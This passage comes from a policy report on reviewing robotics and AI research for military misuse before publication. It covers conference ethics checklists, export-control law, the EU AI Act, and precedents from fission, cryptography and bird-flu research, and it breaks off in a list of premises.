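Many papers on robot learning go to general machine-learning conferences, which ask more about harm. In February 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work, including possible bad consequences, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Seven researchers then wrote ethics guidelines for the conference with support from its 2021 organisers, and other venues have since adapted them. The broader-impact section is now optional, but authors must fill in a checklist.

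Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". This is the clearest prohibition at any of these venues, but it covers very little of robotics, because it depends on the researchers' own goal and misuse usually starts with somebody else's. The rule would exclude a paper on making a warhead more destructive, but not one on following a moving vehicle from the air if the work was presented, perhaps sincerely, as traffic monitoring.

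For other work, NeurIPS asks authors to consider foreseeable ways people could use their technology to injure or kill. It also asks for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access. Authors must give enough information for others to reproduce their results but don't have to release code, so a team could withhold its software, as the Swift team did, and still publish at NeurIPS.

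Reviewers can flag a paper for a possible breach of the code. A separate ethics committee then comments on it, and the authors can read the comments and respond, according to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Each volunteer reviews up to five papers and recommends ways to reduce the harm. When the conference rejected papers for gross violations in the past, it gave the authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

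The NeurIPS ethics review is the closest that any of these conferences comes to a pre-publication safety review. People other than the authors assess the harm, and their comments can change the paper. But the main ethics review in 2026 ran from 6 to 20 July, and NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before or during review. A drone paper and its code may therefore be public before an ethics reviewer sees them. Outsiders also can't tell how often the review changes robotics papers, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers and, when a paper is accepted, lets its authors decide whether to publish the ethics review.

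The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its rules from those of NeurIPS. ICML's *Research Ethics* gives weapons as its example of an application with a direct connection to human rights, and says that papers on such applications should discuss the risks. ICML doesn't expect papers on general-purpose methods to deal comprehensively with speculative or unforeseeable uses, so a paper on a new learning algorithm doesn't have to consider every robot that might run it. The same exemption could also let a paper on a general navigation method leave out military use, although during a drone war that use is neither speculative nor hard to foresee.

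The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) goes furthest, asking authors to consider whether their work could help to injure living beings, for instance by becoming part of a weapon. Almost everyone in mobile robotics would have to answer yes, including the team behind the push-recovery humanoid. TMLR asks authors to avoid excessive speculation and rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds. It also acknowledges that harm often comes from the cumulative progress of many papers, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. Assessing papers one at a time will tend to miss this kind of harm.

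If the invented laboratory submitted a paper on its drone, which navigates by camera when someone jams GPS, CoRL reviewers following the published guide would judge whether the method is new and works. At ICML, someone might ask for a paragraph about weapons. At NeurIPS, an ethics reviewer might recommend giving the weights only to identified groups, and the program chairs would take that advice into account. TMLR would expect the paper to discuss weapons from the start. The laboratory could have put everything on GitHub before submitting to any of the four.

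### How robotics authors answer the NeurIPS checklist

On its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer yes, no or N/A, and add a short justification. According to the guidelines printed with the question, N/A means the paper poses no such risk. The question's examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet, so a roboticist could easily conclude that it doesn't apply to their work.

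The answers below are examples from a handful of robotics papers that include the checklist. They are not a survey, and other authors may well write more.

*FastDSAC* (2026), on training humanoids by reinforcement learning, answers N/A because the team releases no "high-risk dual-use model". *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) also answers N/A, explaining in one sentence that the team foresees no high risk of misuse. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide how many planned movements a robot arm should carry out before it looks again. The team releases code and trained policies, and also answers N/A. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot arm uses touch to plug in USB connectors and peel cucumbers, gives the same answer.

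These answers are probably right. A cucumber-peeling arm gives an attacker almost no marginal uplift, and two more sentences would have been enough to show this. But a team with a dangerous release could write the same few words, and a reviewer who reads "no high risk" learns the conclusion but not how much thought went into it.

*FlyingDrones* (2026) presents a set of simulated pictures for testing how well software can measure the movement of small flying objects. It also answers N/A, but explains why more fully. The stated reasons are that the pictures contain no real people and that the risk is no higher than for other computer-vision tests, and the paper refers readers to guidance on intended use. This explanation covers privacy well but covers the uses of better measurements less fully. Those could include helping an airport spot a drone or helping one drone chase another. The first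 use seems at least as likely as the second, so the release may be a net gain for defenders, but the checklist has no obvious place to make that argument.

*Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) also answers N/A to a separate question about effects on society, on the grounds that the work adds no consequences beyond those that robots with AI already had, "say military usage". This resembles an argument from marginal uplift, but it confuses the kind of harm with the amount. A method that makes an existing weapon cheaper or more accurate adds harm.

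More specific checklist questions can get more useful answers. In response to the question about licences, Nie and colleagues named the terms for most of the models and datasets they had used and noted that one collection of robot demonstrations had no stated data licence. They added that the code for GR00T is under Apache 2.0 while the weights of version N1.7 are under NVIDIA's own licence, which would explain the conflicting labels on that model. Authors might put similar work into the safeguards question if it were about who could use the release for harm and what those people could already get elsewhere.

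Some drone researchers discuss misuse at more length. Three papers on drones that follow spoken or written directions all name surveillance as a risk. *AirNav* (2026) calls the technology clearly dual-use and recommends stating the permitted uses when releasing code and models. *WorldVLN* (2026) advises people to use its code and models mainly for research and simulation. *SatNav* (2026) also names military operations as a risk, but the safeguards it lists are for test flights: a qualified operator, a geofence, an immediate manual override and a plan for when the radio link fails. These guard against accidents rather than misuse. Advice in an appendix also doesn't bind anyone unless the licence repeats it.

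### Laboratories and individuals who refuse some work

Laboratories, unlike conferences, can choose which research to take on. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory in Britain has a short code for defence, dual-use and other contentious research, the *Code of Conduct on Applications of Robotics*. The laboratory promises not to support work whose purpose is to harm people "for any reason", which rules out robotic weapons. It also promises not to commit its members to any particular project or disadvantage them for their choices. Members report their work to the laboratory's board so that the board can monitor it.

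Bristol's rule is wider than the one at NeurIPS because it covers any work meant to harm people, not only work meant to make weapons deadlier. But it also depends on purpose, so it would allow the camera-navigation policy and defence research without a lethal purpose. The promise about individual choice may matter more from day to day, since a doctoral student who doesn't want to work on an army contract can refuse without risking their position. A colleague can still accept the contract, so the rule does more to protect researchers who object than to prevent military use.

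Open Robotics signed the 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots, but acknowledged to ROS users in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that its permissive licences make it difficult, "if not impossible", to keep the software out of weapons. It promised not to help directly with its own expertise or labour, which it described as its policy from the beginning, and encouraged users to work with local lawmakers. Open Robotics could have chosen a more restrictive licence for new versions, but many companies might then have stayed with an old version or moved to another system.

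Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a program that quickly finds and labels objects in pictures and is useful in almost any robot with a camera. On 20 February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its effects. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* quotes him as writing that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

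Redmon offered his own experience during an argument about the new NeurIPS impact statements, after Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example of a paper that researchers should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. Synced reported that Grosse thought predicting social effects takes expertise and should be left to specialists. Redmon rejected the argument that researchers needn't think about these effects because it is hard and other people can do it. Both have a point, since a vision researcher may know little about how armies buy equipment, and a military specialist may not realise what a new detector can do until somebody explains it.

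Others told Redmon that he could have done more good by staying and using his reputation to warn people, or by working only on medical images. His departure also did little to slow the technology. Three other researchers published YOLOv4 in April 2020, two months after his announcement. This suggests that when many people work in a field, one person's refusal affects who publishes an advance more than whether it is published. It doesn't count against his decision as a matter of conscience, since he didn't want to contribute to the harm himself.

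### What funders ask for

A funder can ask about misuse before the research begins, when the plan is still easy to change. Applicants for European Union research money complete an ethics self-assessment as part of their proposal. According to Righetti and Boulanin, the European Commission's guidance for this assessment covers AI in general as well as the weaponisation and misuse of technology. Some other funders may want applicants to map the possible later consequences of their work.

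Since the Commission can make a grant conditional on ethical requirements, this has more force than a conference checklist. But applicants answer before they do the research. Someone who plans to study drone navigation can't yet know whether the method will work, how easy it will be to run or whether a rival will publish it first. The camera-navigation laboratory could have answered every question honestly two years earlier and still be unsure about releasing the weights. A funder would have to ask again shortly before release to catch this.

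Righetti and Boulanin add that such guidance is generally very high-level and rarely addresses the needs of robotics, and that few roboticists seem to know about it. They would like more funding agencies to require a risk assessment as a condition of funding.

### What US and EU export law controls

Export law in the United States and the European Union covers physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending a file abroad can therefore count as an export, even if the researcher doesn't think of it as one.

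Both lists of dual-use items follow the same international agreements quite closely. They cover civilian drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour. They also cover software specially designed to operate such drones, and robots built for special conditions, such as handling explosives or withstanding strong radiation. An ordinary humanoid or a racing drone with a few minutes of battery life generally isn't covered, though some of its sensors may be.

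Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a laboratory would work through roughly these steps:

1. Find out whether the item is military. Items designed as weapons come under a separate and stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.
2. Find out whether the regulations cover the information at all. They exclude most published information and software, and the results of fundamental research.
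3. If they do cover it, look for the item on the control list.
4. Check the country, the recipient and the intended use. Even an unlisted item may need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or certain weapons programmes.

American export regulations treat information as published once anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. Researchers can also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers without first getting permission, if they intend to make it public when a journal accepts it. The few exceptions include some encryption software and computer files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or machine tool. The gun files remain controlled even on a public website, so regulators have already restricted one kind of misuse-ready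 file without restricting open publication in general.

US export law excludes information that results from fundamental research, which it defines as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. Applied research can qualify. The exclusion matters to universities because US law also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Without the exclusion, a professor might need a licence to explain a listed drone's software to a doctoral student from abroad. The exclusion does not cover the drone itself or controlled information that a company supplied for the project.

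The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation reaches a similar result in a different way. It exempts technology and software in the public domain, which it defines as available without restrictions on further sharing, other than ordinary copyright. It also exempts technology from basic scientific research, defined as work mainly intended to discover fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical goal. A study of how legged animals stay upright would qualify as basic research, but a project to make a particular drone navigate without GPS probably wouldn't, even if a university did all the work and planned to publish everything.

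European researchers therefore rely more on the public-domain exemption. It covers information that is already public, but the regulation counts making a file available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. A strict official could argue that the first upload of listed technology needs a licence, as the Dutch government argued about a bird-flu paper in 2012. National authorities apply the regulation, so the answer may depend on the country. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item, for example if it may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

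### When sharing with everyone is easier than sharing with a few

Under these definitions, software that a laboratory shares only with people it has checked may be subject to export control, because it is neither published nor in the public domain. Oddly, the same software may escape control if the laboratory puts it on a public website.

If the hypothetical laboratory's policy were specially designed for a drone that can fly for more than an hour, its software would be on both lists. The table shows how the rules would probably apply then.

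| How the laboratory shares the policy | US rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download it and pass it on | Published, so outside the regulations | Exempt once public, though an authority might want a licence for the first upload |
| Anyone may pass it on, but the licence forbids use in weapons | Probably still published | Probably still in the public domain |
| Only approved groups get it, and they may not pass it on | Covered, and groups abroad may need a licence | Covered, and groups outside the EU may need a licence |
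| Co-authors abroad get it before an open release that nobody can block | Probably fundamental research | Exempt only if the research counts as basic |

At least in the United States, then, export law discourages gated access. A careful laboratory that gated a file would take on legal work, delay and some risk of a penalty, all of which it could avoid by releasing the file to everyone, including the people it was worried about. A ban on use in weapons shouldn't cause the same problem, since it restricts how people use the software but still lets them share it.

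In practice, these export controls are less restrictive than they sound. The drone in the original example is small, and if it flies for only 20 minutes, its software is probably not on the control lists. The laboratory could then give the weights to most foreign universities without a licence, after checking the country, the recipient and the purpose. The check matters because some Chinese universities with strong robotics departments are on the American blacklist. An EU general authorisation makes it fairly simple to export listed software to nine close partners, including Britain, Japan and the United States. The burden is greatest for long-range drones and for recipients outside the usual alliances, where a government might reasonably want to look at the recipient.

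US export law could also complicate a compulsory safety review. If a funder could block publication for national-security reasons, researchers who took its money would have accepted a restriction on publishing, and their results might not count as fundamental research until the funder approved them. Until then, a laboratory working on technology on an export-control list might have to withhold it from its own foreign students. A review that only gave advice, like the one at NeurIPS, shouldn't have this effect. Anyone designing a compulsory review would want to check this with export officials first.

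### The EU AI Act's exclusions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law on AI that a European roboticist is likely to meet, but it doesn't cover most of the work discussed in this report. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. Systems released under free and open-source licences are largely exempt too, unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk or prohibited uses.

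The Act also excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If someone later uses such a system for policing or another civilian purpose, the Act can apply to that use.

ICML reminds authors to comply with the Act where it applies and lists the practices the Act bans, such as collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with a map does none of these. A company that built the policy into an inspection drone and sold it in Europe would have to work out its duties under the Act. The laboratory that published the policy as open-source research would usually have no such duties, and neither would a manufacturer that sold it only to armies.

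## How review before publication has worked in other fields

Roboticists have little experience checking results for potential misuse before release. Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have tried it, under conditions that differ from each other and from those in robotics.

### Four questions about any review

A pre-publication safety review can be anything from a colleague reading a draft to a government ministry that can ban a paper. Four questions describe what a particular review amounts to:

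1. Who reviews the work?
2. At what stage do they see it?
3. By what criteria do they judge it?
4. What can they do about it: advise the authors, delay the release, redact it (remove parts) or forbid it?

The timing of review matters because a reviewer can suggest a different experiment while the research is still being planned, but can only choose between versions of the paper once it is finished.

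Three more familiar kinds of review have purposes other than preventing misuse. Peer reviewers judge whether a result is correct, new and important, so a paper that explains how to build a weapon could pass because the method works. Ethics boards for research on human subjects protect the people who take part. American rules tell these boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, so a board might ask whether a robot could injure a volunteer, but not what an army would do with the control policy. Product regulators test products before companies sell them, so their review wouldn't apply to a laboratory that posts code for free.

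The main precedents for safety review answer the four questions differently.

| Precedent | Who reviews | Stage | Main criterion | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fission, from 1940 | Scientists | Paper sent to a journal | Military value | Advice, which editors followed |
| Cryptography, from 1981 | A US intelligence agency | Finished paper, if the author sends it | National security | Requests to the author |
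| Bird flu, 2011–12 | A US advisory board | Paper sent to a journal | Risk of misuse against benefit to public health | Advice |
| US policy on dangerous biology, 2024 | Universities and funding agencies | Before and during the research | Lists of organisms and of worrying results | Conditions on funding |
| Biology and medical preprints | Server staff and outside scientists | Before posting | Danger to patients or the public | Refusal to post |

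### How physicists kept fission papers secret

In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, a process they called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted laboratories outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Szilard nearly succeeded that spring, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

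Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Enrico Fermi, who had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy, reluctantly agreed to hold back his own results.

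Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its papers. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his two colleagues feared that somebody else would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money. They also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers from the Germans, and they had seen an American news report that falsely suggested a laboratory in Washington had already announced the key result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason: an American letter had gone to a journal before everyone there had joined the agreement. In both accounts, the French had grounds to think the Americans weren't keeping quiet themselves.

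In April 1939 a French team of three published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which was enough to end the plan to withhold such results. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and Weart credits the French paper with setting off official research in both countries.

A year later, with Germany overrunning France, American scientists were more willing to accept secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. When journal editors were unsure about publishing a paper on uranium, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a subcommittee of six and then told the editors whether to publish. The journals published harmless papers, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told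 the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

No law required journals to take part, but 237 were cooperating within a year, and the scheme had grown to cover every field related to defence, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. The withheld studies were published in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

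### What the secrecy achieved

Smyth judged the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", but he added that most American physicists soon went into war work, which left the committee with almost no papers to review. Some of its success was therefore due to the lack of papers.

The two most valuable secrets were withheld before the committee was formed. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep a chain reaction going. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, eventually persuaded him. In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki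 bomb. Szilard wrote back at once, and Turner asked the journal to delay the paper.

German scientists later measured carbon's absorption, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This case is the best evidence here that withholding one result can matter, but it mattered so much because the Germans made a mistake that the published number would have corrected.

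Authors did not always recognise a dangerous result. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a paper describing the first step towards plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission, and protests came from as far away as Britain. The paper would still have been published under a rule that relied on authors to flag their own work, but Szilard or Breit would have spotted the danger immediately.

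The silence may also have helped reveal the American bomb project. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, said that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that the United States was building a bomb. This account is third-hand, from a book quoted on the bookseller Ptak's blog, so it deserves some caution. But it fits Bostrom's warning that suppressing an idea can advertise its value.

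Breit's committee had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. The reviewers knew fairly precisely which measurements mattered. Most of the people involved feared Nazi Germany, and some had fled it. Anyone who read the papers would still have needed uranium and an enormous industrial effort to make a bomb.

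Robotics has almost none of the conditions that helped physicists withhold fission research in 1940. Thousands of groups can train a control policy and post it without an editor's approval. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, American and European laboratories publish many of the methods, and their governments don't agree on who the enemy is. An engineer who is wrong about a drone can usually find out by flying it, for a few hundred dollars. Robotics today looks more like fission research in 1939, when one competitor could undo everyone else's restraint by publishing.

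### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The United States tried a voluntary system again in peacetime, with less success. Until the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American communications, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish strong methods, including the public-key systems that now help secure internet traffic.

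The first official reactions to public cryptography research were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE that publishing it might break export law. The following year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then lifted it after protests.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then convened a study group with members from both sides. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask authors to change a paper or hold it back, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing against any such restraint on research outside government.

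Some authors did submit papers for review, but the scheme couldn't stop a result from spreading once copies existed. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company complied by not publishing it. But John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it to an internet discussion group.

The NSA was the most expert reviewer of cryptography papers available, but it had a conflict of interest. An agency that reads other people's messages benefits when the public uses weak codes, so researchers had reason to wonder whether it objected to a paper because publication was dangerous or because stronger codes would make its own work harder. A defence ministry that reviewed drone research would be in a similar position. It might want to keep a navigation method for its own drones, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a sincere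 worry about terrorists.

Cryptography resembles robotics more closely than fission does. In both fields, people can copy the dangerous part in seconds, and most users are peaceful. Cryptographers had an especially strong case for openness because public attempts to break a code are the best way to find out whether it is safe. That argument applies to robot software that must withstand hacking, but less to a control policy for flying through an area where signals are jammed. Robots also need hardware, which governments can restrict in a way they can't with cryptography. This control is weak for small drones because their motors, cameras and flight computers are ordinary consumer goods.

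### Two bird-flu papers

In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird-flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

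That December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Its members were unanimous, according to California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research*. Berns, Casadevall and other board members explained the decision in *Science*, writing in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012) that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication.

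The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which nobody had been sure of before. It also wanted to keep the methods from people who might release such a virus. Redacting the methods seemed to serve both aims, but only if flu researchers and health officials with a real need could still get them. No system for controlled access existed, and setting one up raised difficult legal questions.

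At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers. The board reconsidered them on 29 and 30 March, after hearing from the authors, flu specialists and security experts and receiving a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

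The majority had concluded that the papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning roughly that the information in them could not be misused right away. As they read the data, the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The majority also feared that redaction would make the United States appear to be hoarding health information, which could damage the cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

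The six dissenters believed Fouchier's paper did enable misuse in the near term, because his modified viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract officials from the ones that mattered. The dissenters also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

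The two sides held largely the same values but disagreed on questions of fact, namely what Fouchier's ferret experiments had shown and how well flu surveillance worked. Eighteen people with expert witnesses and a secret briefing split over the contents of one paper, so three reviewers at a robotics conference could easily split over how widely a drone control policy could be applied.

The US health secretary accepted NSABB's advice in April, according to the board's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

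### Did the review work?

People who think the review worked, although late, can point to what changed between the two votes. After its first reading of two alarming papers, the board asked for caution while the facts were unclear. The researchers then had to explain their results better, and specialists supplied evidence about the benefits. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports Kawaoka's view that the board had come to understand what his work meant for public health. On this reading, the board reversed its decision in response to evidence. The review delayed publication by several months, and the published papers were clearer than the first drafts. The board also set a limit by warning that Fouchier's paper must not include any extra information that would help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne.

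Those who think the review failed point first to its timing. Both teams had finished their experiments before the board saw anything, so the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly how the scientists had made them. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. The board could also only advise, and the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) observes that nobody learned whether the journals would have followed its first recommendation, because the board reversed itself. The methods became public even though a third of the voting members thought they could be directly used for harm.

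The board's reversal is weak evidence of failure, since a board that never changed its mind would be worse. The timing is a more serious problem, and the board agreed with its critics about that. It had already said that institutions should address dual-use questions early in the research, not when a paper is ready to print. There was also no way to share the details selectively, so the choice was between telling everyone and telling almost no one. No known attack has used either paper, which is reassuring. But very few people would both want to release such a virus and be able to make one, so the absence of attacks can't show whether the six dissenters overestimated the risk.

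Biology had advantages here. Two papers from two laboratories were awaiting publication in two journals, and the US National Institutes of Health had funded the work in both. The virus was already on a government list of dangerous organisms, and people could legally handle it only in inspected laboratories with special containment. A team with a new control policy for drones may have no public funder, no journal and no dangerous material that requires a license.

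The outcome of the biology board's review was still messy, which is a reason to doubt that a similar board would work smoothly for robots. But the worst result of a drone paper is much less harmful than a pandemic, so a robotics board could tolerate some mistakes that a biology board couldn't.

### Moving the review earlier

The US government had already begun to address the problem of timing. A day before the board's reversal, it introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

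In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that would replace this and other rules a year later. Scientists would first check whether their project involved a listed organism or toxin and whether it might produce one of several worrying outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment. If so, a committee at their institution would assess the project, and the funding agency would have to approve a plan for reducing the risk. The plan could cover how the team would communicate its results. Work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic would need further review within the government.

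On 5 May 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order pausing federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. He also ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The deadline passed that September without a new policy, so universities that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 rules had to wait for new ones.

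A funder has much more power than an advisory board because it can refuse to pay for an experiment before it begins. But this works only if researchers can tell from a list whether the rules apply to them. A biology list can name organisms, but a robotics list would have to name skills, such as navigating without GPS or directing many drones at once, and nearly every team working outdoors would have some version of them. The drone entries on the export-control lists avoid this problem by using flight time, which is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what the software can do. Funding rules would also not cover companies such as Unitree or NVIDIA when they pay for their own research.

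### Screening preprints

Staff at the preprint servers bioRxiv, which covers biology, and medRxiv, which covers medicine, check every manuscript before posting it, with help from outside scientists. They look for plagiarism, papers that aren't science, and material that could endanger patients or the public, which can include dual-use research. The check usually takes a few days and isn't peer review, so a paper can pass with serious errors in it.

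Screeners at preprint servers can refuse to post a manuscript and suggest that its authors submit it to a journal, where reviewers will have more time. The authors can still post it on their own website. Since the servers don't publish the manuscripts they refuse, outsiders can't easily tell how much dangerous work the screeners catch or how much harmless work they turn away.

Preprint screening would be the easiest of these precedents to copy in robotics, because arXiv is already the field's main preprint server and its moderators already check submissions for other things. Screening would add perhaps a few days to a process that robotics researchers like partly because it is fast. A more serious limitation is that screeners see only the manuscript. The methods section may be the most dangerous part of a biology paper, but in robotics the greatest danger is often in the code and weights,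 which authors post elsewhere. A screener might therefore approve a paper without knowing how polished the software was.

### Two proposals for computing

In computer science, a group of early-career researchers in the Future of Computing Academy published a plan in March 2018 to use peer review to address the harms of research. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), in *It's Time to Do Something*, ask reviewers to require that every paper and grant proposal rigorously consider the work's likely bad effects as well as its good ones.

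Researchers routinely claim that their work will benefit society, despite uncertainty about the future. Hecht and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is therefore no excuse for leaving out the harms. As an initial test, they suggest that papers discuss any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. By that standard, almost every paper on agile or self-navigating drones would now have to discuss weapons.

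They propose that researchers whose work looks harmful on balance describe technologies or laws that could reduce the harm. Reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals that still look harmful, because taxpayers shouldn't fund research that hurts them. But conferences should publish such papers anyway, and the community should consider researchers' choice of projects when hiring and promoting them. This review can change a paper's text and perhaps its author's career, but it can't stop the release of the code. A thoughtful section on misuse doesn't make a dangerous robot control policy any less useful to someone who downloads it.

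The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, made six recommendations in May 2021:

1. Researchers should report what their work contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took.
2. They should make discussing those consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review the consequences earlier, starting when a team is choosing its ideas.
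4. Leaders should praise people who identify possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should make peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, for papers that pose significant risks.

The last of these comes closest to a safety review. The separate panel could recommend redaction, a staged release or limiting the code to approved people, and in some cases it could withhold the paper. The Partnership on AI separates this panel from ordinary peer review because authors would learn to hide risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. Peer reviewers should therefore reward frank discussion of risks, while the panel makes its own assessment without relying on the authors' disclosures. Authors would still have some incentive to hide risks, since being frank is more likely to attract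 the panel's attention.

The advice on what to write is also useful for robotics. The Partnership on AI wants authors to concentrate on the extra capability that their own paper adds (its marginal uplift) and to cite earlier work for the general risks. It also suggests looking harder at techniques that make an activity "vastly more scalable", which describes software for flying fifty drones at once better than it describes a faster racing drone. Reporting the computing power used would help reviewers judge how easily others could repeat the training, although for Swift the cost of computing would hardly have stopped anyone.

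The Partnership on AI acknowledges that reviews take time from people who have little to spare, and that slow or arbitrary ones cause resentment. It also warns that a completed form may persuade everyone that somebody has dealt with the risk, that authors may play down their contribution to avoid scrutiny, and that a published list of possible misuses could guide attackers. The Partnership suggests redacting such lists where necessary while still showing them to reviewers.

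### Evidence that the proposals changed anything

Conferences took up part of the 2018 proposal. NeurIPS introduced impact statements two years later, and the Partnership on AI counts them among the early experiments in responsible publication. It also reports that the term "broader impacts" confused authors. Some thought it meant benefits, as it does in American grant applications, while others wrote only about risks.

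Hecht and colleagues predicted that some authors would paste in standard phrases, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing. Several robotics papers give one-line answers to the later NeurIPS checklist, which suggests that the prediction was right, but not that such phrases are much better than saying nothing.

More discussion of harm may not reduce misuse. Neither proposal included a test of whether review leads authors to withhold a dangerous file or design a safer experiment, and the Partnership on AI presents its recommendations as a first step to try out and adjust. A conference could run such a test with few resources. At submission, it could ask authors which code, weights and data they plan to release, then send a random half of the higher-risk papers to a safety panel and compare what had been released from each half a year later.

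## The case for reviewing robotics research for misuse, premise by premise

Without a trial of safety review in robotics, the case for it rests on argument. People who want a compulsory review, meaning one that could delay or block a release, have to defend six premises:

1. Some robotics releases add materially to the harm that misusers do.
2. People can foresee this at the time of release.
3. Reviewers can pick out those releases without too many errors.
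4. Withholding them, or parts of them, reduces the harm, although others may find the same result.
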